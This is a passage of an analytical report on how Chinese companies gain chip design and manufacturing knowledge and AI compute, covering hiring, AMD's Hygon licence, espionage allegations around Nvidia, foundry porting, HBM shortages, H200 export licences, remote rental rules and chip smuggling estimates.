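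Knowledge of chip design has spread even more openly through hiring. Zhang Jianzhong ran Nvidia's business in China before he founded the GPU company Moore Threads in 2020. Three AMD veterans, Chen Weiliang, Peng Li and Yang Jian, founded MetaX the same year, and two others from AMD, Zhao Lidong and Zhang Yalin, had started Enflame in 2018. Biren, founded in 2019, had a chief executive from the AI company SenseTime but recruited senior engineers from the American GPU makers. AMD had run a large design centre in Shanghai for years. Many of the people these companies needed had therefore learned chip design lawfully from an American employer without leaving China.

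Moore Threads presented its first GPU about a year and a half after its founding. A start-up can't reinvent GPU design in that time, so experienced staff must have saved it years. The company has been much slower to catch up commercially. Its 2024 revenue was 438 million yuan (about $60 million), while Nvidia's in roughly the same year was $130 billion. Part of that gap comes from software, since customers have written their programs for CUDA. Part comes from manufacturing, because the United States put Moore Threads and Biren on the Entity List in 2023, which cut them off from the best foundries. The founders could bring their knowledge of GPU design, but not Nvidia's thousands of programmers or its place in TSMC's production schedule.

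Engineers can take hardware knowledge to a new employer without disclosing trade secrets. An engineer who has spent ten years on GPUs knows which designs failed, how large a cache should be and how long verification takes, and most of that is general skill. A company that wants to keep this knowledge from competitors has to retain her, usually by paying her more than anyone else will. Nvidia can probably afford to do this in most cases, since its staff turnover is low.

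### Licences that come with teachers

The Bucy task force ranked licences with extensive teaching among the most effective ways to transfer technology, and Taiwan's chip industry began with such a licence. In 1976 the American electronics company RCA licensed an ageing chipmaking process to a Taiwanese state research institute and trained about 40 of its engineers in the United States. The foundry UMC grew out of that programme in 1980, and TSMC followed in 1987 with staff from the institute and technology from Philips.

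AMD made a similar bargain in 2016, when it was short of money. It licensed its server processor technology to two joint ventures with a Chinese investment company, Tianjin Haiguang Advanced Technology Investment (THATIC), for $293 million plus royalties. AMD owned 51% of the first venture, which held the licensed technology, and so kept control over the intellectual property. It owned 30% of the second, Hygon, which designed and sold the chips.

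Hygon's first processor, the Dhyana, appeared in 2018 and was very close to AMD's own EPYC chip, except that it used Chinese encryption methods. In June 2019 the Commerce Department put THATIC and both joint ventures on the Entity List, and AMD stopped its support. That month, the Wall Street Journal reported that Defense Department officials had tried for years to stop the deal. AMD replied that it had briefed the government since 2015 and had heard no objection, that the licensed technology was weaker than what others already sold in China, and that it had taken steps to prevent reverse engineering.

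AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, said that the licence covered only one generation of chips, but Hygon went on to develop further generations of processors with more cores. It also added a line of accelerators, called DCUs, with software modelled on AMD's. Hygon raised about 10.8 billion yuan on the Shanghai stock exchange in 2022 and had revenue of about 9.2 billion yuan ($1.3 billion) in 2024, some twenty times that of Moore Threads. It had started with a finished design that customers could use at once because it ran their existing software, so it earned income and gained experience while other Chinese designers were still looking for buyers.

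Outsiders can't easily tell how much Hygon's later chips owe to AMD, because Hygon doesn't publish their designs in enough detail. But Hygon was added to the Entity List three years too late to stop the most valuable transfer. AMD in 2016 is a good example of the companies Bucy's group described, which sold know-how for cash. Today's restrictions would almost certainly block a licence for a leading accelerator, so licensing has narrowed as a route much more than hiring has.

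### Taking a chip apart

Buying a product and dismantling it used to be a very effective way to learn how to make it. As Gilli and Gilli describe, Japan's navy relied mostly on British-built warships in 1905. It bought foreign examples, tested them exhaustively and improved on them, and by 1913 it had commissioned two battleships faster and larger than their British counterparts.

Analysts can learn only part of how a chip was designed and made by taking it apart. They can grind it down layer by layer, photograph each layer with an electron microscope and reconstruct parts of the circuit. They can see how large the transistors are, which materials the foundry used and how the designer divided up the space. When the Canadian company TechInsights took apart a Huawei phone in 2023, it could tell that SMIC had made the processor on a 7-nanometre process. It couldn't work out the yield (the share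 of chips that work) from the pictures, because a working chip looks the same whether 90% or 30% of the chips made alongside it worked.

Photographs of a chip's layers don't reveal how the chip was made. They show how thick a film is, but not the gas pressure that made it so even or the settings that engineers tried first. They reveal more to a chip designer, who can learn from the arrangement of memory and arithmetic units. But tracing all of a modern accelerator's tens of billions of transistors would be an enormous job, and the chip would be out of date by the time anyone finished. Reverse engineering is therefore most useful to a company that already designs chips and wants to know how a competitor solved one problem.

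### The spy ministry and Nvidia

A government that can't get chip know-how through hiring or licensing may try to steal it. In November 2026, Buckley and Barnes of the New York Times described a campaign by China's Ministry of State Security to get hold of advanced chips and gather intelligence about them. Their sources, unnamed serving and former officials from Asia, Europe and the United States, said the campaign had run for at least two years under a team reporting directly to the minister, Chen Yixin. Chen has publicly urged work on technologies that "cannot be obtained by asking, buying or pleading".

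The reported campaign is only partly about knowledge. The team helps Chinese companies acquire and smuggle finished chips, and it collects intelligence on the semiconductor sector and its supply chains. That intelligence could include design files, but none of the officials quoted mentions a stolen design. Smuggled chips provide compute much sooner than a stolen design would, so a spy agency that wants compute quickly has good reason to concentrate on them.

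The same month, American officials alleged that the ministry had worked with a Chinese businesswoman, Alice Huang, to spy on Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who is not related to her. She had been an executive at Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips and is under criminal investigation in the United States for possible smuggling. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. China's government calls the spying claim a fabrication, and Alice Huang hasn't responded to requests for comment.

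Nvidia's board opened an investigation on 8 November over Jensen Huang's relationship with an alleged Chinese spy, and said it had "no reason to believe" that anyone had compromised confidential information, according to IBTimes UK's *Jensen Huang's Relationship With Alleged Chinese Spy Triggers NVIDIA Investigation*. Huang resigned on 12 November, and the board reinstated him 11 days later after President Trump lobbied for him. On 1 December he answered questions from two House committees under oath for nearly 12 hours. WXXI News' *Lawmakers describe 'willful blindness' by Nvidia's Huang about national security* (2026) reports, from a lawmaker's account of the closed session, that he had left his phone and other devices in a room with the woman but had no reason to think she did anything with them. He said he hadn't believed she was a spy.

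Two days later Huang told a Senate committee that he didn't believe he had given her sensitive information, as The Korea Times' *Takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's grilling by US senators* (2026) reports. A senator asked whether the Senate could forensically examine his old devices, which he had returned to Nvidia. Huang answered that he would love to cooperate, according to AP's *NVIDIA CEO faces Senate hearing over spy scandal* (2026).

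Nobody has shown that any chip design was lost. Nigel Inkster, a former director of operations at the British intelligence agency MI6, told Mint that no one had offered solid evidence either way on whether Alice Huang was an agent. He thought Jensen Huang would have been a target mainly for his closeness to Trump and his influence on export policy. A chief executive's phone is also more likely to contain product plans, prices and messages than chip layout files. Those plans, prices and messages could still help a rival. Huawei, for example, could learn which features to expect in the next Nvidia chip and when.

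The board's statement is weak reassurance, though, because it came on the day the investigation began. Google's first inquiry into Linwei Ding missed his main theft. An examination of the devices may find nothing even if someone did read their contents. Huang told the House committees that he had regularly deleted messages, which could make the examination harder.

### AI systems that design chips

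Rivals can also work out the knowledge for themselves, and AI is making this easier for chip design. In 2021 Google published a method, later named AlphaChip, for arranging the large blocks of a chip, and it has used the method for several generations of its TPU. Other researchers disputed whether it outperforms good commercial software. In 2025 Google DeepMind reported that its coding agent AlphaEvolve had proposed removing unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit for an upcoming TPU, and that Google's designers had checked and accepted the change.

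By 2026 AI was doing whole chip-design tasks that had been done by engineers. Bill Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, said in March that moving a library of 2,500 to 3,000 standard circuits to a new manufacturing process used to take eight engineers about ten months. An AI program now does it overnight on one GPU. He added that AI was still a long way from designing a GPU by itself.

The start-up Verkor went further the same month, with a much smaller chip. Its agent started from a 219-word description of a simple processor, wrote the logic, tested it and produced a layout file in 12 hours without human help. The processor would be about as fast on one benchmark as a cheap laptop chip from some fifteen years ago. Verkor didn't manufacture the processor, and couldn't have done so directly, because the agent used an academic research process design kit that doesn't belong to any real foundry.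 An accelerator has vastly more transistors and must work with a particular foundry's rules, memory and packaging. But AI models have improved a great deal since March, so these results probably understate what models can do now.

If this continues, a shortage of experienced designers will hold companies back less. A Chinese company that can't hire a hundred Nvidia veterans might manage with ten and good AI agents, and neither trade-secret law nor export law forbids it to reinvent a circuit. Verification, which takes longest, stands to benefit most because agents can write and run tests all night. The leading companies have the same tools and can train them on private records of past designs and bugs. AI could therefore help other companies reach today's level sooner without helping them overtake Nvidia.

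In 2023 Nvidia described ChipNeMo, a language model trained on its internal design documents and code so that engineers could ask it questions they would otherwise have taken to senior colleagues. Such a model is also a new thing to steal. The more it learns from a company's experience, the more of the company's tacit knowledge can be copied as a file. A thief could ask a good design assistant to explain what it has learned, and so would need less expertise than someone who stole only documents, as happened at Google in 2022.

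Process know-how should take longer to spread. A foundry learns why wafers fail by running thousands of them through its own machines, and it keeps the measurements private. An AI model without those measurements can suggest experiments to a Chinese process engineer, but the engineer still has to run them on real wafers, and each batch takes weeks or months to pass through the factory.

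## Whether a copied design can be turned into working chips

Suppose a Chinese company steals every design file for Rubin, Nvidia's newest accelerator, including the logic code, tests and finished layout. It has capable engineers and plenty of money, but only Chinese factories will manufacture for it. The theft saves the company years of design work, but it still has to redo much of the design to suit a different factory, which then has to produce working chips in large numbers.

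### Why a layout fits only one foundry

A layout is a set of drawings, one or more for each layer of the chip. Every line follows one foundry's rules about how wide a wire must be, how far it must be from the next wire and where it may touch a transistor. Foundries choose different dimensions even when their processes are about equally good. In *Is SMIC N+3’s Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A’s?*, Ahmad and Wagner (2026) cut open two phone chips made with improved versions of 7-nanometre technology, one from SMIC's N+3 process and one from TSMC's N6, and measured the parts under an electron microscope.

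| Feature | SMIC N+3 | TSMC N6 |
|---|---|---|
| Height of a standard circuit | 228 nm | 240 nm |
| Spacing of transistor gates | 57 nm | 57 nm |
| Spacing of the lowest wires | 32.5 nm | about 40 nm |
| Spacing of the next wires up | 38 nm | 57 nm |
| Position of the gate's contact | above the active part of the transistor | off to the side |
| Transistors per square millimetre | 113 million | 108 million |

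SMIC couldn't use a layout made for TSMC's N6 process, because the rows of circuits are 12 nanometres too tall, the wires don't line up and the contacts are in the wrong place. SMIC also has no extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, so it makes its finest wires with a technique that turns each line of a coarser pattern into four. This works only for regular spacings, which the designer has to plan for from the start.

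Most of the logic code could be reused, because it describes what the circuits do rather than where they go. The company's engineers would synthesise it again with SMIC's library of standard circuits, redo the placement and routing, and repeat the timing and power checks. Ahmad and Wagner found only one such library in the SMIC chip, whereas TSMC offers a compact one and a faster one for N6. Wherever Nvidia relied on faster circuits, the copy might have to run at a lower clock speed. The engineers would also need new cells for the on-chip memory and new versions of the analogue parts, such as the circuits that exchange signals with the HBM. Much of the analogue work is done by hand. AI tools like the one Nvidia uses to move its circuit libraries between processes should shorten the job, and the stolen tests would catch many mistakes.

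Size is a bigger problem. Epoch AI puts the density of TSMC's N3P, the process used for Rubin, at about 224 million transistors per square millimetre, twice that of SMIC's best process. The same circuits would need about twice the area at SMIC. Lithography machines can't print a die (a single piece of silicon) much larger than 850 square millimetres, and Nvidia's compute dies are already about that big. The company copying the chip would have to split each die in two, connect the halves and change the design to tolerate the delay between them. These changes would amount to designing a new chip, though Nvidia's design would still be a very good guide.

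Huawei has already had to move its chip designs to a new foundry, much as someone with a copied design would. TSMC made Huawei's phone chips on its 5-nanometre process until American controls ended this in late 2020. Huawei still had all its design files and the engineers who had written them, but no foundry that could use the files. Its next flagship phone chip appeared in late 2023 on SMIC's 7-nanometre process, with one AI core fewer, which Ahmad and Wagner think was probably to save space. Huawei presumably spent much of those three years waiting for SMIC's process. It has since had Ascend dies from both TSMC and SMIC, so a company with the original designers can evidently work with two foundries, though a thief without those designers would be slower.

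### Counting the accelerators

An accelerator needs one or more working logic dies, which do the arithmetic, and several stacks of HBM. Whichever runs out first limits how many a company can make:

*accelerators* = the smaller of (wafers × dies per wafer × yield ÷ dies per accelerator) and (memory stacks ÷ stacks per accelerator)

Suppose a company has 60,000 wafers a year, with 60 dies on each wafer and a yield of 40%. Each accelerator uses two dies, so the company has enough logic dies for 720,000 accelerators. But each accelerator also needs eight memory stacks, and the company can get only 3 million, so it can finish 375,000 accelerators. The table shows how different improvements would change its total compute, measured in accelerators of the original design.

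| Change | Logic allows | Memory allows | Total compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 720,000 | 375,000 | 375,000 |
| Yield doubles to 80% | 1,440,000 | 375,000 | 375,000 |
| Design is 50% faster | 720,000 | 375,000 | 562,500 |
| Memory supply doubles | 720,000 | 750,000 | 720,000 |
| New design needs four stacks, not eight | 720,000 | 750,000 | up to 720,000 |

Doubling the yield adds no compute, because there is no memory for the extra dies. A faster design raises total compute by half with no improvement in the factories. In the last row, a design change adds as much compute as a second memory factory would, at least for jobs that can run with less memory.

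The formula leaves out packaging losses, which waste working dies and memory. Epoch AI assumes that one package in five fails for some of Huawei's accelerators. The formula also leaves out production time. Tom's Hardware cites a JP Morgan estimate that an Ascend takes about eight months from blank wafer to finished processor, while TSMC needs about three months for similar technology. An engineer at SMIC who changes a recipe may therefore wait much longer than one at TSMC to learn whether the change helped.

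### Huawei's shortage of memory

Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) concluded in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* that Huawei's production was limited by high-bandwidth memory (HBM). They expected the Chinese memory maker CXMT to produce about 2 million stacks in 2026, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 Ascend 910C accelerators, which use eight stacks each. They thought Huawei could produce more than 5 million accelerators if it had memory for every die that Chinese foundries could make.

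SMIC's poor yields don't overturn this conclusion. Heffernan's *Sanctions are splitting the AI chip market in two* cites a CNAS estimate of a 26% yield for SMIC's 7-nanometre chips, against 90% at TSMC. Patel and colleagues expected SMIC to have capacity for 60,000 advanced wafers a month in 2026. If a third of those went to Huawei's newer Ascend 950, and each wafer held roughly 140 dies, a 26% yield would give about 8.7 million good dies a year. That is enough for more than 4 million accelerators with two dies each, and half that yield would still be enough for 2 million.

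Epoch AI's median estimate is that Huawei will make 1.5 million accelerators in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025. It splits them by where the memory comes from:

| Accelerator | Memory | Units in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory that isn't HBM, probably Chinese | 750,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled by the end of 2025 | 430,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
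| Ascend 950DT | Newly smuggled HBM | 80,000 |

About two-thirds of the accelerators with HBM therefore depend on foreign memory. Most of that memory comes from a stockpile left over from a gap in American export controls. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) announced controls on HBM on 2 December but gave exporters until 31 December to comply. Samsung sent China 7 million stacks in that month alone, according to Patel and colleagues. Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026.

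Production figures for Huawei's Ascend chips are easy to misread because some count dies and others count finished accelerators. Gulf News' *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China* reported a Huawei plan for up to 1.6 million dies in 2026, including stock. Since the 910C and the 950 each contain two dies, that would be closer to 800,000 accelerators. Huawei's rotating chairman, Eric Xu, said in September 2026 that the company lacked the capacity to supply even China, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*.

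Huawei's 1.5 million accelerators have the combined computing power of 880,000 H100s. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia will ship the equivalent of 23 million H100s in the same year, so Huawei's output is less than 4% of Nvidia's. If Huawei had to rely on Chinese HBM alone, its share would stay at around 1% until 2028.

The reason for the gap changes over that period. In 2026 Nvidia can get about 73 times as much usable HBM as Huawei can get from Chinese makers, and it pairs each gigabyte with 2.7 times as much compute, for a combined gap of nearly 200 times. By 2028 Epoch AI expects the memory gap to shrink to 11 times as Chinese factories expand, while Nvidia's advantage in compute per gigabyte grows to about 9 times. The combined gap would still be about 100 times, but Huawei's weaker chips would account for almost as much of it as scarce memory. These forecasts rest on other forecasts, including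 a guess about how much memory Nvidia will put in a product it hasn't released.

### The data centre at Horinger

Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia shows what this output amounts to in practice. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) puts its capacity at 81,000 H100-equivalents in November 2026, with 170 megawatts for the computing hardware and a capital cost of $6.4 billion. That capacity would have matched the world's largest AI data centre in August 2024, according to Epoch AI's list of record holders. Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips*, reporting on Epoch AI's November article *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, puts Horinger's capacity at 7% of Colossus 2's.

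China's main obstacle is manufacturing the chips rather than powering them, because it can build more power stations to make up for inefficient chips. Horinger gets about 480 H100-equivalents from each megawatt, compared with about 1,170 at Colossus 2, on Epoch AI's August figures. Each H100-equivalent also costs about two and a half times as much at Horinger.

Epoch AI estimates that the site holds about 105,000 Ascend 910C accelerators and 8,000 older 910Bs, though nobody outside Huawei has counted them. It measured the cooling equipment in satellite images, calculated how much heat that equipment could remove and therefore how much power the buildings could use, and then inferred the types of chip from Huawei's sales. The site's substation and backup generators are roughly the right size for the power estimate, but that doesn't show which chips are inside or whether every rack is full.

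Horinger will grow slowly by American standards. Epoch AI expects another building to start operating in December 2026 and one with Ascend 950s in early 2028, bringing the total to 141,000 H100-equivalents. Colossus 2 had nearly eight times that capacity in August 2026.

### Two Chinese memory makers

If memory is the limit, it matters how a Chinese company learns to make it. Fujian Jinhua and CXMT both started in 2016 with state backing to make DRAM. Prosecutors have linked both to secrets from established memory makers, but only CXMT became a large producer.

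Jinhua paid the Taiwanese foundry UMC to develop its technology. American prosecutors alleged that engineers who had moved from Micron's Taiwanese business to UMC brought Micron's secrets with them. In October 2018 the Commerce Department put Jinhua on the Entity List. American toolmakers withdrew their staff from Jinhua's new factory within days, and UMC suspended the joint work. Jinhua had the buildings and machines but couldn't begin volume production as planned without the toolmakers' engineers, spare parts and further deliveries. UMC pleaded guilty in 2020 and paid a $60 million fine. In February 2024, when Jinhua had been on the Entity List for more than five years, a federal judge in San Francisco acquitted it, finding that the government hadn't proved its case.

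CXMT started with a lawful source of knowledge, a large archive of technical documents licensed from Qimonda, a German memory maker that had gone bankrupt in 2009. The documents described technology that was several generations old, and Korean prosecutors say CXMT got more recent knowledge from Samsung. According to Edaily, CXMT recruited a key Samsung researcher in September 2016 who had copied the recipe for an 18-nanometre process by hand into a 12-page notebook. The recipe covered about 600 manufacturing steps, with the equipment and conditions for each. Software that monitors file transfers, like the system Linwei Ding evaded at Google, can't detect handwritten copies.

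Korean courts have convicted several people over the leaks. A former Samsung manager, whom the courts identify only as Kim, was sentenced to seven years in prison in February 2025. An appeals court cut this to six that July because he had cooperated with prosecutors, according to Financial News' *'Semiconductor Technology Leak to China' Former Samsung Electronics Manager Sentenced* (2025). On 22 April 2026 a Seoul court sentenced a former researcher named Jeon to seven years, according to Reuters' *Former Samsung researcher jailed for leaking chip technology to Chinese firm* (2026). He was one of ten people whom prosecutors had indicted the year before. MDToday's *Former Researcher Sentenced to Seven Years in Prison* reports that Samsung had spent about 1.6 trillion won ($1.1 billion) developing the process he leaked. According to Tom's Hardware, the court thought the leak had given CXMT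 a head start, but treated Jeon's low pay at Samsung as a mitigating factor.

CXMT had a recipe from 2016, but it had to get similar results on its own machines and didn't start mass production until 2019. The EUV specialist Ahn Jin-ho told The Korea Herald that yield can vary between factories with the same tools, because operators' experience and the machines' condition differ. CXMT had outside help with this. Patel and colleagues say that it hired engineers from Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron, and that Applied Materials, Lam Research and Tokyo Electron taught it individual manufacturing steps. It also stockpiled years' worth of tools in 2024, when it feared being added to the US Entity List, but as of September 2025 it had not been listed.

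The comparison suggests that continued access to equipment mattered more than possession of secrets, but it is imperfect. The secrets in the Jinhua case covered manufacturing as well as design, so the case doesn't show how a company with only a copied design would fare. CXMT also had its licence and several more years to learn from its mistakes. Jinhua may still succeed, since Epoch AI lists it among the Chinese companies likely to have meaningful HBM capacity by 2030.

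CXMT is finding HBM harder to make than ordinary memory. At the end of 2025 it was putting only about 5,000 wafers a month into HBM. Epoch AI's model, which uses figures from the research firm SemiAnalysis, projects 30,000 by the end of 2026 and 100,000 by the end of 2028. Heffernan cites a Korean newspaper report that CXMT has begun small-scale production of HBM3E, the type in Nvidia's Blackwell accelerators. According to Epoch AI, Chinese HBM in general is still about two generations behind. Part of the remaining difficulty is that American controls restrict some of the best machines for stacking memory. But Patel and colleagues think that older machines would do the job more slowly at little extra cost, and that Japanese suppliers can still provide important equipment. If so, what CXMT increasingly needs is better yields and more practice, which will come with time.

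### How far a better design can help

Chinese designers have done well when they had access to a good foundry. In August 2022, Biren announced the BR100, designed for TSMC's 7-nanometre process, with specifications well ahead of those of Nvidia's A100. American controls later cut Biren off from TSMC. Huawei now has to use SMIC, and Epoch AI expects Nvidia's advantage over Huawei in peak performance per chip to grow from about 7 times to 17.5 times within a year.

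Huawei has nevertheless used chip design to compensate for weak factories. Yield, the share of dies that work, falls steeply as dies get larger because a larger die is more likely to contain a defect. In Epoch AI's example, a process that yields 70% for phone chips of 137 square millimetres would yield only 12% for dies of 800 square millimetres with the same density of defects. The Ascend 910C has two dies of about 665 square millimetres, and for the 950 Huawei cut them to about 400. On the process in the example, that would raise the yield from about 18% to 35%. More of the smaller dies also fit on a wafer, so SMIC would get over three times as many good dies from each one. Each 950 does about a third less arithmetic than a 910C on Epoch AI's scale, but each wafer would still provide more than twice as much compute. TechInsights' *The $100 Billion Question* describes the same strategy of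 pairing smaller dies with advanced packaging.

Patel and colleagues had predicted that Huawei couldn't make even 1 million accelerators in 2026 without more foreign high-bandwidth memory (HBM). They knew that Huawei could use slower memory but thought this unsuitable for leading language models. Huawei designed the 950PR, a version of its 950 chip, to read the user's prompt, which is the stage of running a model that needs the least memory speed. The 950PR makes up half of Huawei's expected output. It eases the shortage for companies that run models and frees scarce HBM for other chips, but it helps much less with training.

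A stolen Nvidia design could also help Huawei with software, because a faithful enough copy could run programs written for CUDA with few changes. Huawei's own software is much less mature. Epoch AI recounts that when DeepSeek tried to train a model on Huawei's Ascend chips, Huawei sent engineers to help, but they couldn't complete a training run and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia. Huawei's Ascend 950 already devotes some of its area to supporting the style of programming that CUDA depends on.

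As a rough estimate from the figures above, a perfectly copied Nvidia design might at best triple the performance Huawei gets from the same area of silicon. Nvidia's B300 has about 7 times the peak performance of an Ascend 950 and about twice the area of logic silicon, so its performance per unit of area is a little over 3 times as high. Part of that advantage comes from TSMC's denser transistors, which a stolen design would not provide. Tripling Huawei's 2026 output would bring it to about 2.6 million H100-equivalents, or 11% of Nvidia's. Unlimited HBM would do more. If Patel and colleagues were right that it would allow over 5 million Ascend 910Cs, those chips would amount to at least 3.8 million H100-equivalents, all with the fast memory that training needs.

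Process know-how, especially for making HBM, is therefore a tighter limit at present than access to chip designs. SMIC's logic process limits the number of accelerators less than its poor yields suggest, though it does reduce the performance of each one. A leak of Nvidia's layouts would set the United States back less than the transfer of a working HBM production line and the people who run it.

Process knowledge can spread too. According to Ahmad and Wagner, SMIC is licensing its N+2 and N+3 processes to the foundry group Hua Hong because the government told it to. heise online's *China's #2 chipmaker reportedly starts 7nm production* mentions earlier reports that SMIC had copied TSMC's first 7-nanometre process. More Chinese logic-die factories won't relieve the shortage while memory is the limit, but they will once the memory maker CXMT catches up.

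Huawei's long-term answer, LogicFolding, is to split a circuit across two dies and stack them. It reports a 54% increase in density for its first phone chip made this way. Accelerators are much harder to stack because their dies are larger and both dies in a stack have to work. With the defect rate in Epoch AI's example, about half of the stacks of phone-sized dies would be good, but only about 1% of the stacks of 800-square-millimetre dies. Nvidia plans to stack denser dies in 2028. The first Ascend to use stacking is due in 2030, and Nvidia's files on how to cool and power such a stack would be useful to Huawei well before then. By 2030 Huawei should also have more memory, so a stolen design could improve many more accelerators than it could today.

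## Getting computing power without the hardware knowledge

A Chinese developer that wants to train a model in 2027 can't wait for Huawei's stacked chips in 2030, but it can buy, rent or smuggle accelerators, or find ways to train with fewer. Each option counts against premise 4, that outsiders have no quick substitute for hardware knowledge.

### Licences to buy the H200

In January 2026 BIS stopped presuming that it would refuse to license exports of Nvidia's H200 and similar chips to China. The H200 does arithmetic as fast as the H100 but has faster memory. BIS set out the new policy in the Federal Register (2026). Besides the TPP limit of 21,000, a chip's memory speed has to be below 6,500 gigabytes a second, which rules out Nvidia's newer Blackwell and Rubin chips. The exporter also has to meet several conditions:

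- It may send China and Macau no more than half as many units of a product as it ships to customers in the United States.
- The sales must not delay American orders or use foundry capacity that American customers need.
- An independent American laboratory must test the chips before they leave the country.
- The buyer must screen anyone who will use the chips remotely.

Between December 2025 and May 2026, the Commerce Department approved 879,000 AI chips for Chinese companies, which had asked for 3.4 million. The House Foreign Affairs Committee released these figures in November, according to Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* (2026). An H200 counts as about one H100-equivalent, so the approved chips would provide roughly as much compute as all the chips Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026.

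In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce official in charge of export controls, told the committee that "very few shipments" of the chips had taken place, according to the South China Morning Post. China's government was also holding the chips back, because it wants its technology companies to use domestic processors. In August it approved the first deliveries, to the internet companies ByteDance and Tencent. James (2026) reports in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that most of each company's allowance still had to stay outside the mainland.

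How many H200s have been delivered since is unclear. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) cites Reuters reports that several large internet companies had received about 10,000 H200s each, while around 600,000 more were in Hong Kong pending Beijing's permission. Nvidia reported $2.4 billion of licensed sales to China for the quarter that ended on 25 October. That would be $4,000 for each of the 600,000 chips, far below the price of an H200, so either Nvidia booked most of the sales of those chips in other quarters or the Hong Kong figure is too high.

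On 17 November, five days after Jensen Huang resigned, Nvidia said it had stopped shipping these chips to China. It gave no reason, according to CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips*. Washington, Beijing and Nvidia have each held up H200 sales at some point, none of them by keeping the chip's design secret.

### Renting chips in other countries

Chinese companies that couldn't import an H200 could still rent faster chips in Malaysia. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS had long advised that providing computing capacity was not an export, because the provider sends the customer no goods, software or technology. Its 2023 limits on Chinese-owned companies abroad covered chips sent "for an entity" headquartered in China, but BIS didn't say whether this included chips that someone else owned and a Chinese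 customer only used, according to the National Law Review.

BIS's May 2026 guidance confirmed those limits but left that question open. As Crowell & Moring point out, it told genuine data-centre operators that they could keep using and servicing their existing chips until further notice. A Chinese company could therefore rent computing power from a cluster in Malaysia, though it was hard for it to own one. ByteDance and Alibaba applied to put 1.12 million H200s in their own data centres in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, and BIS returned all the applications without acting on them.

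The rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 restricts tenants too. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre that they know will provide more than 12 million TPP in total to companies based in China or owned from there. That is roughly 760 H100s, at about 15,800 TPP each. Morrison Foerster note that sites which share their workloads count as one, so an operator can't avoid the limit by spreading a customer's work over several buildings. A data centre that starts serving Chinese customers after receiving its chips also needs permission. Operators that already had such customers have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence.

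ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that rented chips supplied about a fifth of China's compute in November, and a third of the compute in clusters large enough for frontier training. The rented chips amount to about 1.2 million H100-equivalents, slightly more than Colossus 2 had in August. Most of them are probably in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore. These numbers are rough. If 1.2 million is a fifth of the total, China had about 6 million, more than twice the 2.7 million that ChinaTalk reported in the spring in *How Much Compute Does China Have?*. Some of the increase must come from ChinaTalk's new model for estimating compute rather than from new chips.

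ChinaTalk measures the rule's effect by how much it delays Chinese companies in reaching a given amount of frontier compute. It expects a delay of a little over a month by the end of 2028 for every ten percentage points of rented compute that the rule actually stops. The six months in the title would therefore correspond to stopping about half of rented compute.

Moonshot AI, the Beijing company that makes the Kimi models, is especially exposed because it rents the compute it trains on and prefers overseas providers. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to grow from the usual six months to 12 or more if it loses overseas compute entirely, and that capacity inside China couldn't make up the shortfall. Its next flagship, Kimi K4, might then slip to the middle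 of 2027. The forecast comes from one unnamed person. Still, Moonshot has reportedly dropped a $150 million deal for Blackwell chips in Indonesia, and it is looking for capacity in Europe, where a large cluster would also need a licence under the same rule.

There are several ways the rule could stop much less than half:

- It exempts compute used only for commercial recommender systems, such as the software that chooses the next video on TikTok. ByteDance, which owns TikTok, is probably the largest tenant in Johor, and an outsider can't easily tell whether a chip is ranking videos or training a model.
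- ChinaTalk reads the rule as leaving out data centres in the United States, so a Chinese company could for now rent in Virginia, though it expects BIS to clarify this.
- BIS may approve many of the applications, since it has published no criteria for deciding them.
- A court might find that BIS lacks the authority. WilmerHale note that BIS had itself supported a bill to give it power over remote access, apparently because it thought it needed one.

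Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said that the rule "sets everyone back in China", according to *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts* in The Indian Express.

### The scale of smuggling

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's compute. The 90% confidence interval runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million. At the top of that range, most of China's AI compute would have been smuggled.

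Epoch AI used two methods to estimate how many chips had been smuggled into China, then blended the results. The first starts from indictments and press investigations, which together allege that nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents were diverted or went missing. It lowers that total to allow for allegations that may be false and chips that may never have reached China, then raises it to account for undetected smuggling. This gives a median of 530,000. The second multiplies the number of sellers in China's grey market by the number of chips each one probably sells, which gives 700,000.

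The range is wide mainly because nobody knows how much smuggling goes undetected. Epoch AI assumes that between 10% and 80% is detected, with a median of 25%, a figure influenced by research on tax evasion and corporate fraud. The two methods also aren't fully independent, since some of the same chips probably appear in both sets of evidence. But an earlier ChinaTalk estimate of 452,000 falls well inside the range. Later trade data, listed on Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, is consistent with more than $3 billion of chips smuggled along a single route in 2024 and 2025.

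Even the low estimate is a lot of compute for a country that was supposed to get none. Any one developer may still not have had enough smuggled chips to train a frontier model, because the chips are spread among many buyers and a training run needs thousands of them in one place. Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, found numerical patterns in six leading models from four Chinese developers that suggest training on Blackwell chips, which the developers could only have rented or smuggled.

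### Training with less compute

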